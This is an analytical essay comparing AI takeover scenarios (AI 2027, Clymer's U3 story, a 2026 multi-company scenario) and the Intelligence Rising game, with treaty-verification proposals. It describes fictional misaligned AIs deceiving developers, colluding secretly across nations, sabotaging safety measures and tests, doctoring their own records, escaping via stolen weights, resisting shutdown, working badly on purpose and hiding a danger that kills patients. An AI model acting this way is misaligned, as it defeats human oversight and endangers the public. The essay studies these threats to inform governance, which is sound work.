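The bargain in the last column is a kind of lottery, in which one AI is deleted and the other takes everything. Both AIs double their chances of winning because they no longer risk destroying each other. Any lottery that gave Agent-5 between a 40 and 90 per cent chance would be better for both than fighting. If they divided the gain equally, Agent-5 would have a 65 per cent chance and DeepCent's AI 35 per cent. They could also divide the resources in these proportions instead of drawing lots, which is closer to what Consensus-1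 does.

A misaligned AI would weigh its share of the bargain against what it could expect from staying loyal. Suppose it expects to achieve 5 per cent of what it wants (an invented figure) if its government stays in control, since people will want the world's resources for other things and may retrain or replace it. Even the weaker AI would then do better with a 20 per cent share of the bargain. Telling its own government about the other AI would also be risky, because officials who learned that one advanced system had been deceiving its makers would probably examine their own more closely.

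Kokotajlo and colleagues think it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care to some extent about human well-being, although they write the story as if it did not. An AI that did care might get 60 per cent of what it wanted under human control, and would then have little reason to join a conspiracy. Or it might join and insist on better terms for people.

### Clymer's war

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) gives rivalry between states a more violent role. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with a narrated version of the story, introduces Clymer as a technical safety researcher at Redwood Research. The story's AI, U3, automates research inside the company that built it and secretly develops its own goals. Staff worry about its alignment and can't interpret its thinking, but the company ignores most of these concerns because of commercial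 and geopolitical competition.

U3 then takes covert control of the company's computers, sabotages its safety measures and spreads copies of itself, including to rival nations. It fabricates intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers and weaken people's ability to resist. It follows the war with biological attacks that cause society to collapse. It has prepared hidden industrial bases and recruited human helpers, so it can rebuild faster than what remains of the governments.

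U3 exploits a rivalry that existed before it had any plan and that keeps it in use, but it provokes the war itself. In *AI 2027*, a war would have set the AIs back, because they need years of investment and construction and depend on data centres that an enemy could bomb. The threat of war brings them money and factories as long as nobody actually fights. U3, by contrast, has already built up its industry out of sight, so it can let the visible economy collapse.

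U3 has to hide factories and copies of itself from every government, and a single discovery could unite the countries it wants to divide. Kokotajlo and colleagues keep Agent-4 inside its data centre because they think it would lose more from a detected escape than it would gain from a successful one. Agent-5 hides much less, but it needs officials to keep trusting it for years. A government could prepare for U3 by checking intelligence reports through independent channels before using force. This would help less against Agent-5, because its warnings about Chinese weapons come true.

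In both stories, competition leads a developer to ignore early warnings, but almost everything the AI does next is different. The similarity is weak evidence that a real developer would act this way, because people in the same small field wrote both stories in the same year. The differences are a reason not to treat either plot as the expected course of events.

### The assumptions behind the race ending

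The race ending depends on three claims: leaders will defer to advice they can't check, a rival's progress will make this deference look necessary, and AIs can make credible commitments to each other.

#### Would leaders defer?

Leaders often ignore expert advice, and they have many reasons to distrust an AI adviser that a private company built and that newspapers have called out of control. Agencies whose influence the AI threatened would look for its mistakes. Gatlen objects that the politicians and chief executives in *AI 2027* seem unaffected by public opinion, and expects public anger, the press and the 2028 election to matter more than they do in the story.

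Kokotajlo and colleagues reply to part of this in a note on persuasion. Agent-5 only does ordinary lobbying, for a conclusion that many officials already hold. They argue that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist, and they don't claim that a superintelligent AI could talk anybody into anything. Agent-5 also gives excellent advice on other subjects, and officials have plenty to worry about besides whether to trust it.

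The reply is convincing about why officials would use the system, but giving it control of factories and weapons is a further step. That step relies on the AI's good record, which is poor evidence of loyalty. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI is loyal. If a disloyal AI would give equally good advice until it was ready to act, twenty good weeks should leave the estimate at 70 per cent. If a disloyal AI had a 5 per cent chance of giving itself away each week, twenty good weeks should raise the estimate to about 87 per cent. Officials who understood this would look for tests that a disloyal AI was likely to fail, but the officials in *AI 2027* just become more confident as time passes. Their mistake is believable but not inevitable, and opposition parties, courts and foreign governments would all have reasons to point it out.

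#### Does a rival's progress make deference necessary?

The best objection is that, in the plot itself, the American government could have slowed down together with China, which in November 2027 is behind, frightened and willing to make concessions. The government instead hands more power to Agent-5 because it hopes to win.

*AI 2027* forecasts what leaders might do. In 2026, Kokotajlo's team published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out a course the team would prefer. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this scenario, in which the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) cites Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, as saying that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so".

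Still, a government that refused its AI's advice while its rival accepted similar advice could fall behind, at least if the advice was as good as it is in the story. Deference, like the race itself, is then a problem that neither government can easily solve alone. A government most needs to defer when its rival will not negotiate and the AI's help is much better than any alternative. *AI 2027* assumes that the help is very good, but in its scenario China is ready to negotiate.

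#### Could the AIs trust each other?

Two systems that deceive their own makers have good reason to expect deception from each other. *AI 2027* describes a mechanism that does not depend on trust. If engineers can reliably make a superintelligence follow a set of written rules, they can also make one follow a treaty. The parties then gradually replace their old systems with the new one while monitoring each other.

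Suppose that each side has 100 units of computing infrastructure and has replaced 30 of them when one side breaks the agreement. The new AI, which runs on the replaced units, is bound to uphold the treaty, so the cheat's 30 replaced units count for the other side. This leaves the cheat with 70 units against 130. Cheating becomes less promising as the parties replace more chips. Once the new AI runs on most of the infrastructure, it will also search for any data centres that its own country has hidden.

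The method is less secure when one side is stronger. Suppose Agent-5's side starts with 150 units and China's with 100. Until the stronger side has replaced one sixth of its infrastructure, it could break the agreement and still have the larger force. After that, each side would have 125 units. The stronger side could remove its advantage by replacing that sixth before China replaces anything.

Gatlen's deeper objection is that the weaker AI may be unable to tell whether the new system really follows the treaty. Gatlen compares this to the economists' "lemon problem", in which buyers who can't recognise a bad used car refuse to pay the price of a good one. DeepCent's AI might demand so large a share to cover the risk that Agent-5 would rather fight. The negotiators would also have to combine two sets of values, each spread throughout a complicated system. Gatlen estimates a roughly 90 per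 cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transfer its values accurately, but calls this an intuition and admits to limited knowledge of verifiable contracts.

*AI 2027* contains a partial answer. Agent-4 creates Agent-5 by working out how its own network functions and rewriting much of it as readable code, so Agent-5's goals should be easier to extract than those of today's systems. The AIs also have about a year between their first understanding and the treaty, which is much longer for systems that think hundreds of times faster than people. But this answer assumes that Agent-4 solved the alignment problem in about a month. Gatlen gives that a 7 per cent chance, and expects Agent-4 to delay its replacement as long as it can if it isn't sure that Agent-5 will be loyal. The 1.5 million researcher-years of thinking make a quick solution more plausible than it sounds,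 but experiments also need computing time, which extra thinking can't replace.

Gatlen's lottery would avoid having to combine the AIs' values, but it also has a commitment problem, because the loser has to let itself be deleted and no stronger party can enforce the result. If no bargain is possible, each AI has a reason to expose or attack the other. That might give people a warning and a chance to regain control. It might also start the war that the treaty was supposed to prevent, with both countries' weapons already under the AIs' command.

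## How competition between companies changes what the AI can do

Two misaligned AIs can keep a bargain secret more easily if no third system of similar ability could notice it. *AI 2027* has no such system, because OpenBrain is well ahead of every other American company. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, which changes whom its AI has to deceive and where it can look for help.

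### Rivals under one government

Companies in the same country sell to the same customers, who can change supplier within days. They also hire from the same small group of researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that in 2019 DeepMind had so many leading researchers that its breakthroughs attracted more, until competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic began to draw people away. A lead may therefore last only weeks. A company also has to pay for its next data centre, so it has a reason to sell a system that a government project would keep secret.

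No authority can order both the United States and China to stop, but a national government can inspect its own companies, halt a project or force a merger. A company that is falling behind can also sell itself to a competitor.

Each company trains its own AI, so the systems may end up with different goals. If officials distrust their country's only advanced AI, they must keep using it or fall behind. If another company has one nearly as good, they can switch to it, and the suspect AI loses much of its leverage. Much of the plot of the 2026 scenario depends on which governments have an alternative.

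### The race to market

At the start of 2027, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are one month behind OpenBrain. DeepCent is more than six months behind, but it steals Agent-2 and develops it into a model called Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph then let their models reason in an internal code that people can't read, which makes the models more capable. Elaris finds that this also makes cheating harder to catch, so it keeps its model's reasoning in readable text for now to protect its reputation for reliability.

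In May, executives argue over whether to release their newest agents. Some want more time to fix faults and would rather use the computing power for research. Others reply that the first company to market will get the revenue and the investors, and the executives who favor release win the argument. The agents take over much of software engineering and other remote work, and unemployment rises sharply.

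A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that controls its medicine dispensers. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's records show that Neuro-2 knew about the danger and did not tell the engineers. The company withdraws Neuro-2 from sale. Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their most advanced models for security testing, and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

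NeuroMorph also raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent. It gets good results from tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Elaris uses this research to train Elara-3, which reasons in the faster, unreadable way without the bad behaviour Elaris had seen before.

| Company | Most advanced AI by early autumn 2027 | Is the AI aligned? | Share of computing power for safety, summer 2027 |
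|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Agent-4 | No, and it works against its developers | 3% |
| NeuroMorph | Neuro-3 | Uncertain | 9% |
| Elaris Labs | Elara-3 | Mostly | 7% |
| DeepCent (China) | Deep-1, later Deep-2 | No | – |

Competition has mixed effects up to this point. It leads to the use of a faulty product in hospitals, but the resulting deaths alert the public and Congress months before anyone outside OpenBrain hears of Agent-4. Even after the deaths, NeuroMorph starts using Neuro-3 internally, although it cannot rule out hidden misalignment, because OpenBrain is pulling further ahead.

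### The shutdown of Agent-4

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 accepts being switched off. Kokotajlo now calls this a flaw and thinks such a system would probably resist. In the new scenario, Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it and prepares for that. It helps run OpenBrain's security, and it uses that role to let Chinese hackers steal its weights and to hide the theft. DeepCent gives the copy to Deep-1 to study, and the two AIs secretly join forces.

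A warning from OpenBrain's safety researchers reaches the press in October. Elaris and NeuroMorph, which have already discussed merging, now do so. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40 per cent of the combined company, and Elara-3 becomes its only leading model.

The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. The department isolates the copies used for testing from the others and gives them the complete records of both systems. In a week, the two AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its developers, but Agent-4 has altered its own records beforehand and points to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts can say only that Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned", but the President has it shut down anyway.

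The committee in the race ending of *AI 2027* also had inconclusive evidence and kept Agent-4 at work. The President can be more careful because Elara-3 is available and not far behind. However, the scenario's main author, who signs the commentary as Steven, also assumed a somewhat more competent government than *AI 2027* did, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

Chinese experts use Deep-1 to interpret the American test results, and Deep-1 encourages them to doubt the findings. China's leaders find it easy to believe that Washington condemned Agent-4 for refusing to serve American ambitions. They still worry about sabotage, and Deep-1 has learned so much from Agent-4 that it is almost as capable. DeepCent renames Deep-1 to Deep-2 and suspends Agent-4. Both great powers give up Agent-4 within weeks because each has another AI to use instead.

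### Governments with no alternative

Agent-4 gets copies of itself out before DeepCent finishes shutting it down. Meanwhile, American intelligence discovers that China has taken the lead. The President uses his emergency powers over private industry under the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The enlarged company devotes 20 per cent of its computing power to alignment and control.

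Agent-4 then publishes its weights and approaches the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It admits they have reason to distrust it, but argues that they have more reason to distrust Washington, which will soon have an AI far beyond anything they can build. It says that its help would let them keep up and that any country that declines will fall behind those that accept, which is much the same reasoning OpenBrain's managers used about China.

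The United States threatens to restrict trade with any country that runs Agent-4 and to expel its diplomats. It also offers 15 per cent of its AI computing power, with access to Elara-3, to governments that let American inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. Its closest allies get votes on some major decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The allies accept, but more than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and begin to use Agent-4 for minor tasks. The American offer would give them a more trustworthy AI but leave them dependent on the United States.

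As tension rises, some of these governments put Agent-4 in charge of weapons, and it secretly gains access to other countries' military software. In December an Iranian drone attack damages an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress on AI could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 advises restraint, so the United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone force.

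Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a wider war, and in November had put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. They now offer Elara-3 a settlement under which they would leave the Earth alone. Deep-2 would take half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 would take a quarter, and Elara-3 would manage the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which agrees. The other two tell their governments only about the public part of the deal, a treaty on AI arms control.

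The settlement gives up a lot to the weaker side. If the misaligned AIs have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, a government that cared only about how much space it controlled could expect 90 per cent from fighting and would refuse 25 per cent. The settlement makes sense if a quarter of the universe is almost as good as all of it, or if the war would be terrible, and Steven gives Elara-3 both motives.

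To enforce the treaty, governments at first shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. During 2028 they restore it on new chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI the three systems designed together. People eventually settle other planets under a world government led by the United States. China's leaders lose power, having learned too late that Deep-2 had given them up in a bargain.

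Kokotajlo finds this course of events a little too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. Steven tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which its treaty protected many nations' interests, but had problems with both. The final version closely resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and Steven isn't sure whether this reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination.

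### Do more developers make a disaster less likely?

With more developers, there are more chances that somebody builds a misaligned AI and more chances that somebody builds an aligned one. Suppose that each company's AI is aligned with probability *a*, independently of the others, and that when a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems exists, the aligned ones prevent a disaster with probability *c*. One company on its own gives a good outcome with probability *a*. For three companies, the probability is

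*a*³ + 3*a*(1 − *a*)*c*,

where *a*³ is the chance that all three systems are aligned and 3*a*(1 − *a*) is the chance of a mixture. Three companies are safer than one when

*c* > (1 + *a*)/3.

The aligned systems have to succeed at least 43 per cent of the time if *a* is 0.3, and at least 57 per cent if *a* is 0.7. The threshold is higher in the second case because a single developer would already be fairly safe. Competition may also lower *a* by making every company hurry. The table shows the chance of a good outcome for some invented values.

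| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, *a* = 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three companies, *a* = 0.3 | 3% | 34% | 66% |
| Three companies, *a* = 0.2 | 1% | 25% | 49% |
| Three companies, *a* = 0.1 | 0% | 14% | 27% |

If haste cuts each company's chance of aligning its AI from 0.3 to 0.1, three companies are more dangerous than one, even if an aligned AI can always stop the others. In Intelligence Rising, an aligned AI can in effect never stop the others, since one failed safety check is enough for everyone to lose. In the 2026 scenario, the checks partly work, and people keep the Earth and a quarter of the universe.

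The argument that competition adds danger depends on companies responding by cutting safety work that would have made a difference. Steven gives this effect little weight because OpenBrain has no close American competitor in *AI 2027* yet spends only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment, which leaves little to cut. The scenario therefore can't show how much harm competitive pressure does, and real companies that do more safety work would have more to cut.

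Steven also expects competition to bring powerful models to the public sooner, which lets people see what AI can do and demand more scrutiny. This works only if early failures are serious enough to attract attention and mild enough to recover from. Four deaths in a hospital meet both conditions, but nobody can control how severe the first accident will be.

For one AI to expose another, at least one developer has to succeed at alignment. Steven thinks this becomes more likely with more developers, but admits he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI Futures Project's team. A more pessimistic reader doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned. The companies' failures also have to be different. If they all use the same training methods and those methods produce misaligned AIs, a third company only adds another misaligned system.

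The aligned AI also has to be ready in time. In the forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo points out that in the race ending, academics or minor companies might work out in 2028 how to align a human-level AI, but too late to matter, and OpenBrain and its AI might sabotage their efforts. Elara-3 is useful as an examiner because it is only one month behind, and it could hardly fill that role if it were a year behind.

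Even a capable and honest examiner may fail to convince people. Elara-3 has the advantage of telling the truth, since a false story eventually conflicts with some fact, and it can expect human support once people know which AI to trust. Agent-4 has the advantage of being able to lie, cause harm and act without permission. Commercial rivalry makes it harder for people to judge which AI to trust. Elaris ends up with most of OpenBrain's computing power after its AI testifies against OpenBrain's, so a sceptical official might reasonably question whether a competitor's AI is the right witness. An examiner from a company with nothing to gain would be more persuasive, but such a company is unlikely to have a good enough AI.

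More systems also give a misaligned AI more possible accomplices. Deep-1 becomes Agent-4's accomplice, and for a few weeks in October, Elara-3 is the only advanced AI known to be outside their partnership and fit to examine Agent-4.

### Companies and blocs in Intelligence Rising

In the usual version of Intelligence Rising, each government has one company, so the game can't show directly whether three American developers are more dangerous than one. It does show how people in these roles divide into camps. The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them as effectively a single actor.

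The American government team had to spend its early turns persuading companies to join it, and the companies often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. In quite a few games, companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or helpful policies. By mid-game, players had usually set up joint organisations, either for industry-wide safety research or for building AI with the government. The American companies in the 2026 scenario come together in a similar way, but much faster.

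Company players talked to governments about safety but neglected it in their own research. A government learns little from such talk if a careless company can say the same things as a careful one. It would learn more by inspecting the companies' work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think their experience supports rigorous audits of companies close to radically transformative AI, but players rarely made audits a priority.

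In the scenario, the President shuts down a company's best model and sells most of its computers to a competitor within a few weeks. The American government's weakness in the game casts doubt on this central step. Players very rarely used the Defense Production Act, apparently because the companies had become too rich and influential by the time the government might have wanted to use it. American partnerships therefore often left the company in charge of deployment. The rules contribute to this, because an American team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass an extra check that represents opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. If OpenBrain had been able to resist as companies do in the game, Agent-4 might have stayed in use during the legal dispute, and Elara-3's evidence would have been much less useful.

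The game and the scenario also differ in how much smaller countries matter. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, the designers tried adding teams that had no advanced AI research and no authority over companies that did. These teams had few options and tended not to affect the outcome much. In the scenario, such countries bring the world close to war because Agent-4 gives them an advanced AI they could not have built. A designer could explore this by letting a model's weights become public halfway through a game.

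### How close the leading companies are

*AI 2027* began with the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. The newer scenario's one-month gap looks closer to recent experience. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index, on which GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes performance at the frontier as converging.

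First place can also pass from one company to another within weeks. In Epoch AI's figures for the frontier, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 with 144.6 points, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it on 16 April with 147.1.

These rankings measure the gap between companies only roughly. A model can lose first place to a newer one from the same company, as o3 did to o3-pro, so a company may lead for longer than any of its models. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. But Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for o1 is 2.8 points wide, which is more than two months of progress. A government that relied on such tests might be unable to tell which of two companies was a month ahead.

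Also, the rankings cover models that outsiders can test, while the race in both scenarios is mainly about systems that companies use internally. The two can differ, as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows. If one company keeps a much better model to itself, the race could look close in public tests when it isn't, and no competitor would have an AI capable of checking that model.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, also affect how many organisations have access to a fairly advanced AI. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. Smaller countries therefore have access to better AI than they do in the scenario, and an escaped AI would have less to offer them unless it was far ahead of what they could already download.

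### What readers doubted

Several readers of the AI Futures Project's blog thought that the scenario gave governments and the public too much credit. One argued that people would forget four hospital deaths within days, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change policy. Even then, the reader thought, the public would demand an end to AI rather than better alignment. Steven replied that job losses and the release of advanced models would add to the alarm, and that the strongest measures in the story come from the President, whom defence and intelligence officials would brief directly. But Steven also thought it plausible that people would not care until too late. In that case, competing companies would still release faulty AIs, but without the public reaction that makes up for this in the story.

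Another reader asked on the same blog whether a merger of two leading AI companies would violate antitrust laws. A court challenge could easily take longer than the few weeks available in the scenario. The President could perhaps use emergency powers to allow the merger, but in the scenario Elaris and NeuroMorph merge before he uses them.

There was also some doubt about whether Deep-1 would share power with Agent-4, a cleverer AI that had just deceived its own developers, when it could have kept Agent-4 confined and copied its methods. Steven answered that Agent-4's weights would be hard to interpret, and that Agent-4 would deliberately work badly unless it got a full partnership. Deep-1 also expects to lose to the Americans, who have more computing power, and believes it could still persuade DeepCent's staff to switch Agent-4 off. Steven agreed that a slower, more cautious merger would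 have been more rational. A slower merger would have given Agent-4 less time to strengthen Deep-1 before DeepCent suspended Agent-4, and the United States might have kept its lead.

A reader who doubted the final settlement noted that the misaligned AIs would have to prove how much damage they could do, although they had strong reasons to hide their weapons. Steven answered that the AIs planned to attack at once if Elara-3 refused, so a warning would give it little time to prepare. The same reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty they had reason to suspect. Steven thought they would have little choice, because the alternatives were war or an American superintelligence, and all the AIs would be urging them to sign.

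The story also leaves out any fight over chip factories. In a longer draft, Steven had estimated that cyberattacks would slow AI progress by about 10 per cent. He expected countries to prefer them to bombing because they would provoke less of a backlash. The reader who raised the point thought that attacks on power supplies and employees could slow AI progress much more. Steven thought an attack on Taiwan was plausible and had considered writing a separate scenario about it. Such an attack would affect all the American companies at once, and a chip shortage could leave the government with fewer AIs to choose from.

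## Agreements between rivals as a defence

A government can risk switching off a suspect AI if it has another one to use instead, or if its rival pauses at the same time and each side can see that the other has stopped. Pausing together doesn't give up the lead, and fear of losing the lead is the main reason people in these scenarios keep using AIs they distrust.

The invented numbers for the committee's vote on Agent-4 illustrate how large the effect could be. Continuing was worth 0.7, and pausing to investigate would raise the chance of a safe outcome to 0.95 if DeepCent did not take the lead in the meantime. If the chance of losing the lead is 60 per cent without an agreement and 10 per cent with one, then at an enmity of 0.5 a pause is worth 0.59 without the agreement and 0.89 with it, so the committee should pause only if there is an agreement. With the agreement, even members with an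 enmity of 1, who consider a Chinese success as bad as a disaster, would value a pause at about 0.86 and switch to voting for it.

An agreement could also weaken the AI in other ways. Leaders who don't expect a war have less reason to give the AI factories and weapons. If the two governments exchange evidence about dangerous systems, they are less likely to blame each other for an AI's attack. The exchange also makes it harder for an AI that has lost its developers' trust to find protection in the other country.

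An agreement between rivals would leave a misaligned AI with some leverage. A system that runs hospitals and power grids is hard to switch off even without a rivalry with China, and a treaty does not change the system's goals. Countries outside the agreement might still want its help, as more than a dozen do in the 2026 scenario with several companies. The AI could also offer to help either party cheat on the agreement.

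### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, only one side holds back at first. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, the same margin by which it votes to continue in the race ending. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its expertise fivefold. They isolate older copies of Agent-4 and ask each about its research. The copies all claim the work is too complicated for people to understand, but when the researchers press them for details, they tell contradictory lies because they can no longer coordinate their stories.

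Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. It is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and would notice a plot. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead, as opponents of the slowdown had predicted.

The President responds by using the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. In December 2027 China's leaders fear that this advantage will become insurmountable. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers in both countries think the necessary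 checks would work, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to be seen giving in. The talks produce no agreement, and Washington tightens its export controls.

By February 2028 the United States is ahead again, and its cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40 per cent. Safer-3, a later model in the new series, describes three strategies to the President: contain American AI, race to overpower China, or compromise. He chooses to race. China's leaders suspect that their own AI has the same fault as Agent-4, but rather than examine it they order DeepCent to adopt a quick fix that everyone present hopes will work. The Americans have so many computers that they can now be careful and China can't.

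In July, after both AIs have become superhuman, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 makes a secret deal with the American AI Safer-4 for a minority share of the resources of space. DeepCent-2 doesn't care what happens to the Chinese government, and would let the Americans replace it with a puppet state in return for a share a few per cent larger. Chinese leaders hear only about a public treaty that seems to give both countries almost everything they want. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup removes the government.

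The treaty prevents a war, but DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, keeps what it gained from the race and uses it to obtain a share of space. If the diplomats had succeeded in December, DeepCent-2 would have had much less to bargain with.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this ending. They wrote it by asking what would most probably leave people in control after the same bad start, and *AI 2027* describes it as the harder of the two endings to write. They prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they reject many of the later decisions and consider the technical assumptions optimistic. The ending also leaves a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials in command of the AIs, and the story does not reveal whether they give up that power or use it to end democracy. Yet in 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that many people, including those at Anthropic and OpenAI,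 seemed to be aiming for something like this ending.

### Treaties in Intelligence Rising

Players in Intelligence Rising can propose an agreement on any turn, but they make few agreements, usually late and in a hurry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that deception was common even when the teams had agreed to go slowly and focus on safety. When the facilitator privately checked who was complying, at least one participant with large AI resources was usually cheating.

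The game makes cheating easy, since teams can hide their research and each has its own way to win. But an agreement that needs every party to comply may fail even when the parties are fairly honest. If each of four teams independently complies with probability 0.8, all four comply only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Each team would have to be about 95 per cent reliable for the chance of full compliance to reach 80 per cent. The facilitator can discover cheating by asking, which no real inspector can do.

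American elections make commitments less dependable. The facilitators saw efforts on AI policy suffer when an election moved the presidency to the right, while the Chinese team was generally more consistent about reducing risk. They also saw that even American players were poor at switching from a president of one party to one of the other, so some of the disruption may come from players' exaggerated ideas of how a new president would behave. But a Chinese negotiator would also worry that the next president might abandon a real treaty.

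Leaders also have much else to deal with, such as the economic, military and cultural problems they face in RAND's Tsunami while bringing AGI into their societies. The best results in Intelligence Rising required early recognition of the danger, trust that teams had built over years of game time, and strict verification. A team that first considers a treaty on its last turn cannot have any of these. Even with the best agreement, the game still ends with the safety roll.

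Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to believe that an agreement has to protect the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A state that expects its rival's AI to overthrow it has little reason to keep a promise to slow down. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does not meet this condition, because the treaty leads to the fall of the Chinese government. If Chinese leaders had foreseen this, they would have had strong reason to refuse the treaty, and perhaps to fight.

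### What each side has to see

Inspectors who want to enforce a limit on AI development need to know where the chips are, what they are computing and how people are using the finished systems. The location of the chips is the easiest to establish. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have much of it. It says inspectors can already check, or will soon be able to check, how much computing power there is, roughly where it is, and how it is divided between training models and running them. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes it hard to hide. But an attacker could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets, so a government that fears an attack may be reluctant to provide one.

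Training is harder to check because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. The chips in a large training run must exchange huge amounts of data, so one method is to limit the connections between them. A draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It would allow such limits. It would also require owners to switch chips off if inspectors had no other way to be confident that nobody was using them for a forbidden purpose. An inspector who could see the whole computation might be able to copy the model's weights or learn how the company trained it, so both sides need a device that reveals very little beyond whether the work is permitted.

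The use of finished systems may be the hardest to check. A company could train a permitted model and then secretly use it for forbidden research or for weapons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political difficulties. Few armed forces would let a rival examine the software in their drones, and any that did could change it after the inspectors left.

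*AI 2027* describes four ways to check a treaty, with different weaknesses.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | They may miss a well-guarded hidden site |
| Switching chips off | Inspectors confirm that the chips are not running | Both countries lose a very large amount of computing power |
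| Monitoring devices | A sealed box holds the chip and a device that reports what it is doing | Someone may tamper with the box, so inspectors have to keep returning |
| AI lie detectors | Officials answer questions about whether their country is cheating | The technology does not work well yet, and politicians do not want it |

Switching off every chip is the simplest rule to check, but it also makes a hidden data centre more valuable. If one side hides 5 per cent of the computing power that existed before the treaty, and research slows in proportion, the hidden site needs 20 years to do what used to take one. But if every other chip is off, the cheating side is the only one making progress and will eventually be ahead. If the big data centres keep working under supervision, their owners can stay ahead of the hidden one while using safer and less capable AI. A treaty that allows some research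 may therefore last longer than a total ban, although it needs more complicated checks.

### When AI systems do the checking

People can count chips and see whether a building is drawing power, but they can't yet determine a model's goals as directly. The more capable the model is, the more help they need from other AI systems to assess it.

In June 2028, in the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell Chinese diplomats that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China could run in its own data centres, but the American model Safer-4 designed them, so the Chinese instruct their older models to build and run them. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at the data centres where they took place.

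The Americans are right, but each Chinese decision makes sense for a government that distrusts its rival. A model's weights are the most valuable thing a spy could steal, and an American test might be a weapon. China has to rely either on a foreign AI with a motive to lie or on its own computers, which are secured by DeepCent-2, the AI under suspicion. An agreement made before DeepCent-2 took over their security would have spared China this choice.

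The American government has a similar problem without knowing it. AI systems wrote most of the tests of Safer-4 and most of the argument that it is safe, and some researchers beg for more time. In the race ending, too, an AI that officials trust brings them a treaty, and both countries replace their chips. Events look much the same from the White House in both endings, although the American AI is loyal in only one, so officials can't use the treaty to tell whether their AI is loyal.

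An agreement is safest when people can check it without advanced AI, for instance by counting chips or confirming that a data centre is off, and least safe when it depends on a promise that a particular superhuman system has good goals. Agreements that rely on monitoring devices fall between the two. In *AI 2027*, the assurance that these devices would resist tampering comes mainly from the AIs, which could have their own reasons for giving it.

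### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a story about the course the group would prefer. The American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave plausibly, which includes trying to cheat. In a tabletop exercise with a similarly cautious American government, a human team won easily by pausing.

In the story, several alarming advances convince Washington that it can't control events while the race continues. The US president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says that China shares the American fears and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither side trusts the other, so the plan has to work even if both cheat as much as they can.

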